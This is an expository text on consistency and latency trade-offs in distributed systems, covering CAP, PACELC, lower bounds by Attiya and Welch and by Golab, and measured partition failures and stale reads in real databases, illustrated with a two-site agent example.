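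De Haan and colleagues think it isn't yet clear from the evidence whether a patient with a divided brain is one agent or two, and they propose an experiment. A patient would choose freely among four options by imagining something different for each, and researchers would use a scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere. Two independent agents should make the same choice only about one time in four. Uncorrelated choices would be strong evidence against a single mind, but matching choices would be weaker evidence for one, because the hemispheres share a lifetime of habits.

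### Litmus tests for unity

Engineers who design computers with several processors have their own test of whether parts act as one, called a litmus test. It is a tiny program whose possible results show what order a machine guarantees. In one, a processor writes a new price and then sets a flag to mark it ready, while a second processor reads the flag and then the price. If the second can see the flag set and still get the old price, the machine does not guarantee that processors see each other's writes in order.

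Nagarajan proposes similar tests for consciousness in a 2026 position paper, *Is Consciousness the Brain's Consistency Model?* He starts from global workspace theory, in which many unconscious processes compete for a small shared workspace and the winner's content goes out to all of them. He thinks this resembles a protocol that puts parallel events into a single order, and he conjectures that the stream of consciousness is that order.

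Nagarajan's unity test gives a system two hard tasks, first separately and then together in the same time, and divides the quality of the joint work by the quality of the separate work. A ratio *R* near 1 means that the tasks don't interfere, and a ratio far below 1 suggests that both must pass through one bottleneck. He tried the test on small language models with 15 coding tasks. Models that took turns at a shared workspace scored 0.08, models that worked in parallel scored 0.25, and a parallel control with the same computing power scored 1.0. He considers this a clean separation, but the parallel models also scored far below 1, which he attributes to competition for resources. Most of the drop from 1.0 to 0.08 therefore occurred without a shared workspace.

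The other test concerns introspection. A monitor watches the workspace and can put forward its own answer, which should help on hard tasks and do harm on easy ones. Over 67 coding tasks, Nagarajan fitted the line

*R* = 2.60 − 1.66 × *W*

where *W* is the accuracy without the monitor's answers and *R* is now the accuracy with them divided by *W*. On this line the monitor does harm only when *W* is above about 0.96, and then costs at most 6 per cent. Some of the slope is also built in, because a system that is already perfect can't improve, while one that nearly always fails has plenty of room to. When the monitor replaced one of the ordinary models instead of joining them, the harm was much larger, and some partly correct tasks fell to zero.

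Nagarajan hasn't run the tests on people, and he offers the results as illustrations of a method. Older experiments on divided brains come close to his unity test, and their results conflict. Some patients could remember two sequences at once, which suggests that their hemispheres didn't share a bottleneck. But de Haan and colleagues list tasks on which the hemispheres still appear to share one, such as the attentional blink, in which someone who has just spotted one target misses another that follows closely.

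A bottleneck also doesn't prove that the parts agree. Nagarajan himself notes that a simple lock, which lets one process work at a time, would pass the unity test. The truck example suggests a more direct test of coherence, which is to show each hemisphere its own picture and then ask each whether the other side had one. If both answer "no", their answers can't fit any single order of events.

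## Why does agreement take time even when every link works?

Links work most of the time, so West can usually ask East whether the offer stands. But if East is in London and West in New York, West has to wait at least 56 milliseconds for an answer, the same round trip that Borrill's links would need. *The dangers of conditional consistency* (2019), a post on Abadi's blog, attributes this delay to the laws of physics, which prevent the parts of a widely spread system from communicating instantly. A better network can't remove the delay, so West must either wait for East's answer or act without it.

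### Why systems keep copies at all

Abadi's 2012 argument for PACELC starts from a point Johnson and Thomas had already made, that systems need copies of their data because machines break. Some component will eventually fail, and its data can't be copied afterwards, so a system that has to stay up must keep copies even when nothing is wrong. Those copies must be far apart to survive the loss of a whole data centre. Abadi mentions hurricanes, terrorist attacks and the Amazon cloud outage of April 2011, caused by a single network configuration mistake.

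Once a system keeps copies of its data, every change has to reach all of them, and the designer has to decide whether anyone waits until it does. Waiting keeps the copies consistent but increases the response time, which Abadi calls latency. Unlike the choice that CAP describes, this one exists even when every link works, because the mere possibility of a failure makes copies necessary. Abadi concedes that the two choices overlap, since an unavailable system is effectively one with extremely high latency, and he puts the boundary at a typical timeout of a few seconds. He was thinking of websites, where he reports that an extra 100 milliseconds can sharply reduce the chance that a customer continues or returns.

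An agent with distant sites would want copies of its shared state even if its machines never failed. West consults the offer because it has customers in New York, who may not wait while it asks London. So Abadi's conclusion applies to the agent without the part about failures, as long as the shared state is enough like a database record.

### Three ways to send a change

Abadi lists three places to send a new change: every replica at once, an agreed master site, or whichever site is convenient.

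Sending each change to every replica at once can leave the replicas with different values, even if every message arrives. Suppose East sets a price to 90 while West sets it to 110, and each site applies its own change first and then the other's. East ends up with 110 and West with 90. To prevent this, the sites have to agree on an order before they apply either change. They can run an agreement protocol, which takes time, or send every change through one machine that puts the changes in order, which takes time for any site far from that machine. If several machines share the ordering, they must agree with one another.

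Some changes don't have to be put in order, such as adding names to the list of customers who have failed to pay. But a site can still read its copy of the list before the latest name arrives, so the list isn't linearizable.

With an agreed master, one site orders all the changes to a record and sends them to the others. Suppose East is the master for the offer. Who waits then depends on whether East lets a withdrawal count before West has confirmed it, and on whether West reads its own copy or asks East. The times below assume that every message takes 28 milliseconds and that computing takes no time.

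| Arrangement | East withdraws the offer | West checks the offer | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| East waits for West to confirm; West reads its own copy | 56 ms | 0 ms | None once East counts the withdrawal as made |
| East does not wait; West asks East | 0 ms | 56 ms | None |
| East does not wait; West reads its own copy | 0 ms | 0 ms | West signs an offer that East withdrew up to 28 ms earlier |

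With more sites, a master that waits for all of them has to wait for the slowest. If the other sites read from the master instead, they can't use a nearer copy when the master is overloaded or has failed. In all three arrangements, a change made at West has to reach East before it can take effect.

According to *Light Cone Consistency* (2026), a result called the LAW theorem shows that a linearizable system cannot serve reads locally if its master does not wait. Designers who give up linearizability can still limit the inconsistency by numbering the changes, so that each site sees them in the same order, or so that users at least always see their own changes. Both guarantees are weaker than linearizability.

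A master can also wait for some of the replicas and let the rest catch up. Engineers write *N* for the number of replicas, *W* for the number that must have a change before it counts, and *R* for the number that a reader consults. If

*R* + *W* > *N*

the two groups share at least one replica, as two majorities do. With five replicas and *W* = *R* = 2, the change may be at two replicas while the reader consults two others. Larger groups are safer but slower, because each operation has to wait for more distant replicas. Abadi adds that overlap alone does not achieve linearizability. One missing step is the one that came up with Nataf and Moses, in which a reader lets other sites know what it has read, and this takes still more messages.

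The last possibility is to let any site accept changes to any record. If a site waits for the others before committing a change, it is delayed as long as a master that waits, plus the time needed to detect and resolve simultaneous changes. If it doesn't wait, the replicas can diverge, as the two prices did.

Abadi concludes that waiting is reasonable within one data centre, where messages travel quickly, but that over long distances a system cannot avoid choosing between low latency and consistency.

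### PACELC and its four classes

PACELC combines a designer's choice during partitions with the choice during normal operation, which gives four classes. In 2012, Abadi sorted well-known databases into these classes by their default settings.

| Class | During a partition | When the network works | Abadi's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA/EL | Gives up consistency to keep answering | Gives up consistency to answer faster | Dynamo, built by Amazon for services such as its shopping basket |
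| PC/EC | Gives up availability | Accepts slower answers | VoltDB |
| PA/EC | Gives up consistency | Accepts slower answers | MongoDB |
| PC/EL | Gives up availability | Gives up consistency to answer faster | PNUTS |

Users of Dynamo and similar systems could change the settings, for example by raising *R* and *W*, so the PACELC class describes a configuration more than a product.

Availability has a looser meaning in PA than in the CAP theorem. When a partition cut off MongoDB's master, the other machines elected a new one, and the old master saved its unreplicated changes in a separate directory for people to reconcile by hand. The minority side could not serve requests, so the system was not available in Gilbert and Lynch's sense. Abadi still labelled it PA because the partition caused more trouble for consistency than for availability.

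He later called this example somewhat "hand-wavey" in *Hazelcast and the Mythical PA/EC System* (Petrik, 2018), a post that appears under another name but is written in the first person as the inventor of PACELC. PA/EC systems puzzled him because an application that runs on one must be able to repair inconsistencies after a partition. Once that code exists, the application might as well accept inconsistencies when there is no partition too, and gain speed. He found a real case in Hazelcast, which keeps programs' data in the memory of several machines. A master serves all reads and writes to a given item. If the master fails or a partition cuts it off, Hazelcast appoints a new one, even though the new master may lack the latest changes.

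During a partition, each side can end up with its own master, a condition called split brain. Hazelcast has an optional protection that stops the smaller side, but that side can take tens of seconds to detect how small it is. In the meantime, the two masters can accept conflicting changes.

Abadi thinks PA/EC is useful when availability comes first but repairing each inconsistency is expensive, as when a company has to refund a customer. That fits many of an agent's decisions. On an ordinary day, West might check with East before signing anything, because getting out of a contract costs money. When the link between them is down, West might still open the floodgates of its dam without asking, because the water would keep rising while it waited. An agent could also put different records in different classes, so one label for the whole agent would hide important differences.

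In the Hazelcast post, Abadi also qualifies PACELC. Most Hazelcast customers run their programs in the same place as Hazelcast's machines. Every request goes to a nearby master, and the other copies serve only as spares, so requests are both fast and consistent. Abadi says that PACELC assumes requests may come from anywhere, and that its second half no longer applies if they all come from one place. An agent that did all its work in London, with a spare copy in New York, would be in this position.

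Part of the delay returns, though, if the agent must not lose any decisions. Suppose London burns down just after deciding to withdraw the offer. The spare copy in New York is sure to have the decision only if London waited for New York to confirm it, which takes 56 milliseconds. A spare copy across the street would be quicker to update, but the same fire could destroy it.

### What PNUTS shows

PNUTS stored data for Yahoo, such as the user records it could read whenever someone viewed a page. Each record had a master, which accepted changes and sent them to distant copies without waiting, and any copy could answer a read, so neither East nor West in the example would wait. If a partition left the master on the smaller side, PNUTS by default refused changes to that record, because two masters might otherwise have accepted conflicting changes.

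This pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if partitions had been the reason for weak consistency, and Abadi regards it as his clearest evidence. Fast reads are the obvious explanation for the stale data.

The evidence is good for PNUTS but inconclusive for other systems. Abadi concedes that CAP probably had more influence on Dynamo, Cassandra and Riak. These systems accept changes at any site during a partition and have code to reconcile them afterwards, so their designers must have had partitions in mind. Once that code existed, the designers could easily use it to give faster answers when the network was working too. PNUTS also benefited from its old copies during partitions, since people could still read records whose master was unreachable. How often real networks break, and how much delays matter in practice, have to be measured.

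Abadi explains that a PC/EL system keeps at least its usual level of consistency during a partition and gives up availability to do so, though the label can seem to mean that the system becomes more consistent. If the agent worked like PNUTS, West would go on reading an old copy of the offer during a partition, as it might at other times, and the agent would refuse to change the offer if the partition had isolated the offer's master copy. A PC system may therefore not be consistent by Gilbert and Lynch's definition.

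### Two claims on one truck

Abadi's argument covers the arrangements that engineers use, but somebody might still invent a cleverer one. Sandberg and Lipton (1988), in *PRAM*, proposed a shared memory that can reach an inconsistent state, and advertised it as simpler, faster and cheaper than existing ones. Their report also contains a limit on the speed of memories that do stay consistent. Attiya and Welch, in *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability*, later stated its assumptions precisely and proved it. If *r* is the longest time a read can take, *w* the longest time a write can take and *d* the network delay, then under sequential consistency

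*r* + *w* ≥ *d*

The proof uses two records, and we can illustrate it with the agent's only truck. As before, each site writes its claim in its own record and then reads the other site's record. Suppose a write takes 15 milliseconds and a read takes 10, for a total of 25, while a message takes 28.

1. East posts a claim at noon while West does nothing. By 25 milliseconds past noon, East has checked West's record and found no claim, which is correct.
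2. In another run, West does the same at noon while East does nothing. West finds no claim either.
3. In a third run, both do this at noon. East's first message about its claim reaches West at 28 milliseconds past noon at the earliest, when West has already finished. West has seen exactly what it saw when it acted alone, so it again finds no rival. The same goes for East.
4. As before, no single order of the four operations fits, because the site whose claim came second should have found the other one.

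Here the sites fail because they finish too soon, even though the link works, whereas in the earlier case no messages could pass. Attiya and Welch's proof holds even if every clock is exactly right and every message takes exactly 28 milliseconds. Gilbert and Lynch's Corollary 1.1, by contrast, no longer holds once there is a known limit on delay.

The limit applies to the sum of the read and write times, so a designer can choose which operation to slow down. Attiya and Welch describe two protocols that meet it exactly when clocks are perfect and delay is constant. In one, a site sends out a change, waits 28 milliseconds, applies it and reports that it is done. The other sites apply it on arrival, so every copy changes at the same instant and any site can read its own copy without waiting. In the other, a write finishes at once and every read waits 28 milliseconds, so any change made before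 the read began has time to arrive. Both protocols are linearizable. Mavronicolas and Roth, whom Attiya and Welch cite, showed that designers can also divide the waiting between reads and writes in any proportion.

An agent that reads its plan a thousand times for each change should put the delay on changes rather than reads. It would then wait 28 milliseconds per change, instead of a total of 28 seconds over the thousand reads. Slow reads make more sense for a log that every site adds to all day and hardly anyone reads.

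Designers don't have this choice for some shared objects. Attiya and Welch also consider a queue, such as a list of jobs that any site may add to or take from. Adding a job can be instantaneous, but taking one needs at least *d* in the worst case, even under sequential consistency. If one job is left and both sites take the next job within 28 milliseconds, neither has heard from the other, so both get the same one. Slowing the additions does not help. The sites can avoid the wait by dividing the jobs in advance, as with escrow, but then they no longer share one list.

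Another weakness of sequential consistency, which Attiya and Welch mention, is that sequentially consistent records may not stay sequentially consistent when combined. In the truck example, the record of East's claim is sequentially consistent on its own, because West could have checked it before East posted anything, and the record of West's claim is too, for the same reason. The contradiction appears only when the two are read together. Likewise, separate teams could each build a sequentially consistent store, one for promises and one for prices, and an agent that used both might still be inconsistent. Linearizable records, by contrast, stay linearizable when combined.

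### What an uncertain delay costs

When clocks are perfect, linearizability is no slower than sequential consistency. Attiya and Welch found a difference when the sites' clocks run at the right speed but show different times, and message delay varies between *d* − *u* and *d*, where *u* is the uncertainty. Sequential consistency still allows one kind of operation to be instant. For example, reads can be instant while writes take up to 2*d*. Under linearizability, both reads and writes need time proportional to *u*.

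Their proof uses shifting, a technique developed to study clock synchronisation. A site cannot observe real time, only its own clock and the messages it receives. If everything at one site, including its clock readings, happened slightly earlier, and message delays stayed within the permitted range, no site could tell the difference. But the real-time order of events could change, and linearizability depends on that order.

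The argument for writes needs three sites: East, West and South. Suppose messages take between 28 and 40 milliseconds, so *u* is 12, and suppose every write takes less than *u*/2, or 6 milliseconds. East sets the price at 90, West then sets it at 110, and South reads it. The shift moves everything at East 6 milliseconds later and everything at West 6 milliseconds earlier.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
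|---|---|---|
| East sets the price at 90 | from 0 to 5 ms | from 6 to 11 ms |
| West sets the price at 110 | from 6 to 11 ms | from 0 to 5 ms |
| Messages from East to West take | 40 ms | 28 ms |
| Messages from West to East take | 28 ms | 40 ms |
| South begins to read at | 12 ms | 12 ms |
| South gets | 110 | 110 |
| The correct price | 110 | 90 |

Messages to and from South take 34 milliseconds before the shift and 28 or 40 after it, so every delay stays within the permitted range. South sees the same things in both runs, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong after the shift. The claim is therefore false, and a linearizable write takes at least *u*/2.

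Attiya and Welch proved a lower limit of *u*/4 for reads. Kleppmann credits the stronger limit of *u*/2 to Mavronicolas and Roth's *Linearizable read/write objects* (1999). Attiya and Welch's limit for writes assumes two sites that write and a third that reads, and their limit for reads assumes two that read and a third that writes. They remark that their fast protocols for perfect clocks still work with a single writer and a single reader.

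Kleppmann simplifies this by treating the uncertainty in message delay, *u*, as roughly equal to the longest delay, *d*. He does so because a message on the internet can take far longer than the minimum when the network is congested or has to resend it. He concludes that linearizable reads and writes both take time proportional to *d*.

The simplification may not suit an agent whose sites are very far apart. Suppose a message between two of them always takes between 600 and 602 seconds. The delay *d* is about ten minutes, but the uncertainty *u* is only two seconds, so Attiya and Welch's lower bound for writes is one second. Mavronicolas and Roth give protocols for nearly synchronized clocks in which reads can take a few multiples of *u* if writes take about *d*. A site could then check a shared goal within seconds and be sure of the answer, as long as every change to the goal takes about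 ten minutes. As with Gilbert and Lynch's time-out protocol, the guarantee fails if a message ever takes longer than the assumed maximum, here 602 seconds.

### Golab's proof for a single record

The limit on *r* + *w* does not carry over directly to the asynchronous model that Gilbert and Lynch used for CAP. That model sets no limit on how slow a message or processor may be, so a read or write can take arbitrarily long. *Proving PACELC* (Golab, 2018) gives a limit that holds run by run instead. Let *d* now be the shortest time a message can take. If a system is linearizable in every run, and one site's write overlaps another site's read and both finish, the lengths of the two operations add up to at least *d*.

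The proof needs only one record. West reads the offer while East is withdrawing it, and returns either "withdrawn" or "our offer stands".

If West returns "withdrawn", a message must have left East after the write began and reached West, perhaps through other sites, before the read ended. Without such a message, the read could have finished before the write began, with no detectable difference at either site. West would then have returned "withdrawn" before East had made that decision.

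If West answers a read with "our offer stands", a message must have left West after the read began and reached East before the write ended. Without such a message, the read could have begun after the write ended, and West's answer would have been out of date.

Either way, a message crossed between the beginning of one operation and the end of the other. Since the operations overlap, that period can't be longer than their combined duration, so *r* + *w* ≥ *d*. If the withdrawal takes 5 milliseconds over a 28-millisecond link, a read that overlaps it must take at least 23 milliseconds. East has to receive a message even from a site that is only reading because, as Nataf and Moses explained, only chains of messages can establish the order of two operations in an asynchronous system.

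Golab then derives CAP from this limit. Suppose a system always answers, even when the network loses every message, and that in one such run East's write and West's read take 5 milliseconds each. During those operations, neither site can tell whether the messages are lost or will arrive an hour later. So the operations could take just as long in a run where every message arrives after an hour, and a small change in timing makes them overlap. The limit then requires the two times to add up to at least an hour, but they add up to 10 milliseconds, so the system is not always linearizable.

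He offers the two theorems together as a formal statement of PACELC. The CAP theorem covers what happens during a partition, and the limit on response time covers what happens without one. The second theorem implies that even on a perfect network with instant processing, a linearizable system can't guarantee that reads and writes both take less than half the delay. Between East and West, half the delay is 14 milliseconds.

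Practical systems do worse, because they wait for confirmations instead of relying on exact delays. If reads are local and every replica must confirm a write, the write takes at least 2*d*. If both operations wait for a majority, each takes at least 2*d*. Golab adds that the version with local reads achieves only regularity, a weaker standard that lets a read overlapping a write return either the old or the new value. Alice and Bob's football scores would meet this standard, since the write was still spreading when each of them looked. Golab's limit holds even for regularity.

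This proves less than the slogan "latency or consistency" suggests. Attiya and colleagues describe the proof of PACELC as an extension of results for sequential consistency, and the limit applies to consistency standards about as strong as that or as the regularity Golab uses. Weaker kinds of consistency may require no waiting, so whether an agent has to wait depends on which kind it needs.

### Delay-sensitivity instead of CAP

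In the abstract of a talk on Attiya and Welch's paper, Kleppmann (2015) objected that CAP leaves out response times, which often matter more than tolerance of network faults, and called it "a pretty boring theorem". His critique of CAP proposes replacing it with a classification of operations by whether their response time grows with the network delay. An operation that must wait for messages is delay-sensitive, written *O*(*d*), and one that a site can finish alone is delay-independent, written *O*(1). The table gives the best any algorithm can do when network delay has no known limit and the clocks are not synchronised.

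| Standard | Write | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | Delay-sensitive | Delay-sensitive |
| Sequential consistency | Delay-sensitive | Delay-independent |
| Causal consistency | Delay-independent | Delay-independent |

Under sequential consistency, a designer can also make writes fast and reads slow. Under causal consistency, a site can read and write without waiting for other sites. Sites exchange changes in the background and hold back any change that arrives before the changes it depends on. Kleppmann cites proofs from 2011 and 2015 that no stronger standard allows this, though Attiya and colleagues note that the two proofs use slightly different versions of causal consistency and concern records that can return several values at once. Under causal consistency, West could still sign a withdrawn offer, because nothing that had reached West depended on the withdrawal.

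Kleppmann argues for the framework because it treats slow links and broken ones as the same problem. If the sites keep resending lost messages, a break of three hours looks like a delay of up to three hours. He would then use availability as engineers do, with a time limit of, say, 500 milliseconds. If the delay is 28 milliseconds each way, West can ask East and answer after 56. If the delay rises to a second, asking takes two seconds and West misses the deadline, whether or not this counts as a partition. A site that answers from its own copy is unaffected.

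This also simplifies the conditions under which a cut leaves West without a safe option. One condition was that the cut lasts past the deadline. In Kleppmann's terms, it is enough that East's news can't arrive before the deadline, whether because the link is broken or because its delay is too long. A very distant site with urgent decisions to make may be in that position every day.

In this framework, the delay that matters with a single master is the delay to that master. With majority voting, it is the delay to the slowest site in the fastest majority, so losing contact with a few remote sites may not add any delay. Kleppmann mentions COPS, a design that is linearizable inside each data centre and causally consistent between them, so no request has to wait for a distant data centre. An agent could copy this if its sites were groups of machines, each in close agreement internally and loosely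 connected to the others.

Kleppmann calls his framework a first draft and says it contains no new proofs. He would prefer to describe delay as a probability distribution instead of a single number. The *O*(*d*) notation does not distinguish between an operation that crosses the network once and one that crosses it four times. The difference is small inside a data centre, but between distant sites one crossing could take ten minutes and four could take forty. Lee and colleagues' CAL theorem, which *Maxwait* (2026) calls a quantified version of CAP, relates delay, consistency and availability in equations.

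Kleppmann would replace CAP with his delay-sensitivity framework, which seems right for somebody designing a working system. Golab's derivation of CAP from a limit on response times supports him. Kleppmann's framework leaves out only the case of a link that never recovers, because he assumes that resent messages eventually arrive. If a link never recovered, a delay-sensitive site would wait forever, and a delay-independent one would keep acting on a copy that nobody can update.

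## Which limits working databases more, broken links or delay?

Kleppmann's framework treats a broken link as a very long delay. That simplifies the theory, but a designer still has to know which does more harm in practice. The answer depends on how often links break, what damage remains afterward, and how much delay hurts sites on an ordinary day. Engineers have measured all of this for databases, mostly before 2019.

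### How often networks break

In his 2010 blog post *Errors in Database Systems, Eventual Consistency, and the CAP Theorem*, Michael Stonebraker argued that network breaks are rare and that designers were giving up consistency to guard against them. He listed eight kinds of error that a database must survive, only two of which are network breaks. He thought CAP offered no guidance on three of the others. If a program enters the wrong price, every replica holds the wrong price. A bug that crashes one replica will crash the next one when it runs the same transaction. A flood can destroy a change before it is copied to another site.

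Stonebraker called partitions inside one cluster of machines "exceedingly rare" and those between distant clusters "quite rare", because long-distance networks have spare routes. When a long-distance break happens, it usually cuts off a small part of the system, and the majority can carry on. He relied on his experience and gave no counts, and he disclosed ties to four database start-ups. He cited VoltDB as one of the products that made the right choice, and its makers argued along the same lines that October. They had a commercial interest in the answer, but Volt Active Data's *Clarifications On The CAP Theorem And Data-Related Errors* (2010) offers a sensible test, which is to weigh how often an error occurs against how hard it is to hide from users.

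Counts from large networks make breaks look more common than Stonebraker's experience suggested.

| Network | What went wrong | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Several Microsoft data centres | On average, 5.2 devices and 40.8 links failed each day | Median repair about 5 minutes, longest a week |
| CENIC, which serves California | 508 breaks isolated part of the network in five years | Median 2.7 minutes for software faults, 32 minutes for hardware faults |
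| Google's Chubby, in its early years | 9 long outages in 700 days, 6 of them linked to the network | More than 30 seconds each |

These numbers do not all count the same thing. A failed link isn't a partition if traffic can go round it. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability*, which covers seven years of operations at Facebook, notes that spare hardware and alternative routes hide many such failures. At Microsoft, though, spare equipment improved median traffic during failures by only 43 per cent.

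The CENIC figure works out to one partition every three or four days across a network of more than 200 routers. If each partition cut off a single router, and all routers were equally likely to be affected, any given router would be cut off about once every two years. So the network's operators would see partitions often, even though someone running one database on it might wait years to see one. Engineers at large financial firms, which spend heavily on their networks, report that they hardly ever see partitions.

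The best evidence for Stonebraker's side is Google's database Spanner, which keeps replicas around the world. It gives up availability during a partition, so it is CP in CAP's terms. But Brewer, who had joined Google by then, called it "effectively CA" in 2017 because it fails so seldom that the teams who use it don't write code to handle its outages. Those teams can use it more than 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows about five minutes of outage a year.

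Google also sorted Spanner's incidents by cause. Users' own mistakes, such as overloading the system, accounted for 52.5 per cent, software bugs for 13.3 per cent and network trouble for 7.6 per cent. Users' mistakes mostly hurt only the users who make them, and excluding them raises the network's share to about 16 per cent. That is close to the result of a survey, cited in the Facebook paper, of 597 outages of web and cloud services between 2009 and 2015. Network incidents contributed to 15 per cent of those outages and were the second-largest cause. Still, no network incident had caused a large Spanner outage by 2017. The two biggest came from bugs that hit every replica of a database at once, and Stonebraker thought CAP was no help with errors of that kind.

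Brewer, who works at Google and admits some bias towards Spanner, credits most of its availability to the network rather than the database. Google owns the routers and links between its data centres, and each centre normally has at least three separate fibres. The main remaining risk is a bad configuration change that breaks several paths at once. Chubby, which runs on the same network, went from nine long outages in 700 days to 99.99958 per cent availability, or about two minutes of long outages a year. From 2009 its engineers occasionally shut it down on purpose to keep finding out which other systems depended on it. An agent that sends messages over other people's links can't expect this level of availability.

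### What a break leaves behind

In December 2012, a software update went wrong at GitHub, which stores programmers' code, and blocked much of its internal traffic for 90 seconds. GitHub's file servers worked in pairs, with one ready to take over from the other. In some pairs, each server lost contact with the other, treated it as failed, and sent it an order to shut down, a safeguard meant to prevent both from being active. The orders arrived when the network recovered, and both servers shut down. Staff then had to work out, pair by pair, which server had been in charge, and the repair took five hours.

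In *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems*, Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues (2018) examined 136 failures caused by broken links in 25 widely used systems. They took 88 from developers' bug reports and 16 from reports by Jepsen, a project that tests distributed databases, and found the other 32 with a tool that cuts links on purpose. They classed about 80 per cent as catastrophic, meaning that the system crashed or broke its own guarantees, though their system-by-system count gives 104 of 136, or about 76 per cent. Data loss was the most common result, at 27 per cent. In 90 per cent of the cases the system gave no warning, and in 21 per cent the damage remained after the links were restored.

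By comparison, an earlier study of 198 serious failures of all kinds, in five of the same systems, classed only 24 per cent as catastrophic, although it used a looser definition. But these percentages are shares of failures, not of partitions. Alquraan and colleagues searched for failures, dropped the minor ones, and left out any that a crashed machine could also have caused. A partition that did no harm left no bug report, so we can't tell from the study what share of partitions are harmless.

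The study does contradict Stonebraker on one point. He thought that databases easily survive the loss of a single machine, which he considered the simplest kind of partition, but Alquraan and colleagues found that 88 per cent of the failures they studied could happen when a break isolated just one machine. Unlike a crashed machine, an isolated one keeps working. If it was the master, it may go on answering from its own copy after the others have elected a replacement, as happened in VoltDB and other systems. Letting customers reach only one side of the break is a common precaution, but it isn't enough, because 64 per cent of the failures could happen with customers on only one side or neither. In the data-processing system MapReduce, for example, if the manager loses contact with the program running a job, it starts another as if the first had died, so both finish and the customer gets two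 results.

Majority rule can also go wrong. In one case, five servers, A to E, held copies of the same data in the database RethinkDB:

1. A and B lost contact with D and E, while C could still reach everybody.
2. An administrator told D to reduce the number of copies to two, so D and E became the whole group.
3. C, which was no longer a member, deleted its log, including the record that it had left.
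4. A and B had not heard of the change. They went on counting C as a member, and C answered them.

A, B and C were a majority of the old group of five, and D and E made up the whole new group of two, so the two groups could accept conflicting changes to the same data. An agent that regrouped its sites during a network break would run the same risk if a site could lose its record of having left the group.

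Breaks like this one, which separate some machines while others can still reach both sides, caused 29 per cent of the failures. Alfatafta, Alkhatib and colleagues, from the same laboratory, found such failures in 12 popular systems and concluded in *Understanding Partial Network Partitioning* that they happen easily.

The CAP theorem doesn't explain most of this damage. It doesn't require a system to lose data, let two programs hold the same lock, or stay broken afterwards. Stale reads and unavailable data, which the theorem does predict, make up only about 20 per cent of the failures in the study. Alquraan and colleagues blame many of the rest on flawed designs, and think reviews could have caught most of them. Each partition probably does more damage because partitions are rare and engineers seldom test how their systems behave during one.

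A database can stay consistent while a link is broken and still fail after the link returns. In July 2013, the master billing database of Twilio, a telephone and messaging company, lost contact with its replicas. Nobody appointed a second master, so the records stayed consistent. When the link came back, all the replicas requested a complete copy at once and overloaded the master. Engineers restarted it, but it loaded the wrong settings, showed every customer's balance as zero and rejected changes. Each call or message then triggered a new charge to the customer's credit card. Within 40 minutes, Twilio had overcharged 1.1 per cent of its customers.

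### What waiting costs

Cassandra, a database that usually keeps three copies of each record, lets users choose between a weak read, which checks one copy, and a quorum read, which checks two and compares them. The builders of Spinnaker, a rival database, timed both, and Abadi cites their results as evidence that a quorum read can take four or more times as long as a weak one.

Distance caused little of the delay in the Spinnaker test, which ran on ten machines connected to one switch, with most of the data already in memory. Cassandra's quorum reads were slow because each one gave two machines work to do and then had to compare their answers. They took 1.5 to 3 times as long as Spinnaker's consistent reads, which each went to a single leader, even though they gave a weaker guarantee. However, Spinnaker's writes took 5 to 10 per cent longer than Cassandra's, and when a leader failed, its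 group of replicas could accept no changes for between 0.4 and 4 seconds, in addition to the 2 seconds needed to notice the failure.

In *Data Consistency Properties and the Tradeoffs in Commercial Cloud Storages*, Wada, Fekete and colleagues (2011) studied the question as customers. Amazon's SimpleDB offered both consistent and eventually consistent reads, and they found no benefit from choosing the eventually consistent ones. This seems to contradict the Cassandra result, but Abadi points out that Wada's team worked inside one Amazon region. The team suspected that SimpleDB sent consistent reads to a master copy, which adds little delay if the master is nearby and not too busy. A customer on another continent would have noticed the extra delay, and Amazon warned that consistent reads might be slower.

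If Spanner's replicas are on different continents, a write takes tens of milliseconds or more, because a majority of them must agree on it.

Spanner also waits to allow for uncertainty in its clocks. Google's clock service, TrueTime, gives the time as an interval that is certain to contain the correct time. Suppose the interval is 8 milliseconds wide when East withdraws the offer. East stamps the withdrawal with the latest time in the interval, then waits to report "done" until the earliest possible current time is later than the stamp, which takes about 8 milliseconds. Any change that begins after that, at any site, gets a later stamp, so the stamps agree with the real order of events. This wait is a practical form of the delay that Attiya and Welch proved uncertainty requires. It adds little to Spanner's total delay, because the leader waits while its messages to the other replicas are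 in transit.

In return, Spanner can answer many reads quickly. Each replica tracks the time up to which its copy is complete, and it can answer reads as of any earlier time without contacting other replicas. If West's copy were complete up to noon, it would show for certain whether the offer stood at noon. Such reads usually remain available on both sides of a partition. But a customer who wants to sign at 12:05 needs to know whether the offer still stands, and a copy complete only up to noon can't show that.

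### How often the old value shows

Wada's team measured how often a site that doesn't wait gets an old value. Their program wrote the time of day into a SimpleDB record about every three seconds and read it back dozens of times a second, for five minutes of every hour over 11 days in October 2010. During the first 450 milliseconds after a write, weak reads returned the new value 33 per cent of the time. After half a second, more than 99 per cent were right. Consistent reads were always right. In 23 per cent of the pairs of successive weak reads during those 450 milliseconds, the program got the new value first and then the old one. A site that relied on weak reads could therefore show that the offer was gone and then show it as available again.

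One third is the share to expect if SimpleDB kept three copies, put each change into one of them at first, and sent each read to a copy at random. In general, if a change has reached *W* of *N* replicas and a reader consults *R* of them at random, the chance of missing the change is

C(*N* − *W*, *R*) / C(*N*, *R*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. With three replicas and *W* = *R* = 1, this gives 2/3. With five replicas and *W* = *R* = 2, it gives 3/10. Peter Bailis and colleagues developed estimates of this kind, which they called probabilistically bounded staleness. They also took into account how fast changes spread, so that a designer can say how likely a read is to be current, say, 10 milliseconds after a write.

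Another of Wada's experiments shows that this spreading matters. The program wrote two new values in quick succession and then read the record. If each change had gone to one random copy and stayed there, about 44 per cent of the reads would have missed both, but only about 0.1 per cent did. About 66 per cent returned the first new value and 34 per cent the second, so the second write seems to have pushed the first one out to all the copies.

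Other services returned far fewer stale reads than SimpleDB. Wada's team saw none on Amazon's S3, although Amazon documented it as only eventually consistent, and none on Microsoft's Azure. On Google App Engine, 11 of 3.3 million weak reads returned an old value.

In *Existential Consistency* (2015), Lu, Veeraraghavan and colleagues reported what they believed was the first measurement of this kind for a large web service in everyday use. They studied TAO, Facebook's store of records about people and their connections, which guarantees only eventual consistency. A blogger's *Paper review* (2016) gives the result as 5 violations per million reads. Another summary, also called *Existential Consistency*, gives 0.0004 per cent in normal operation, or 4 per million.

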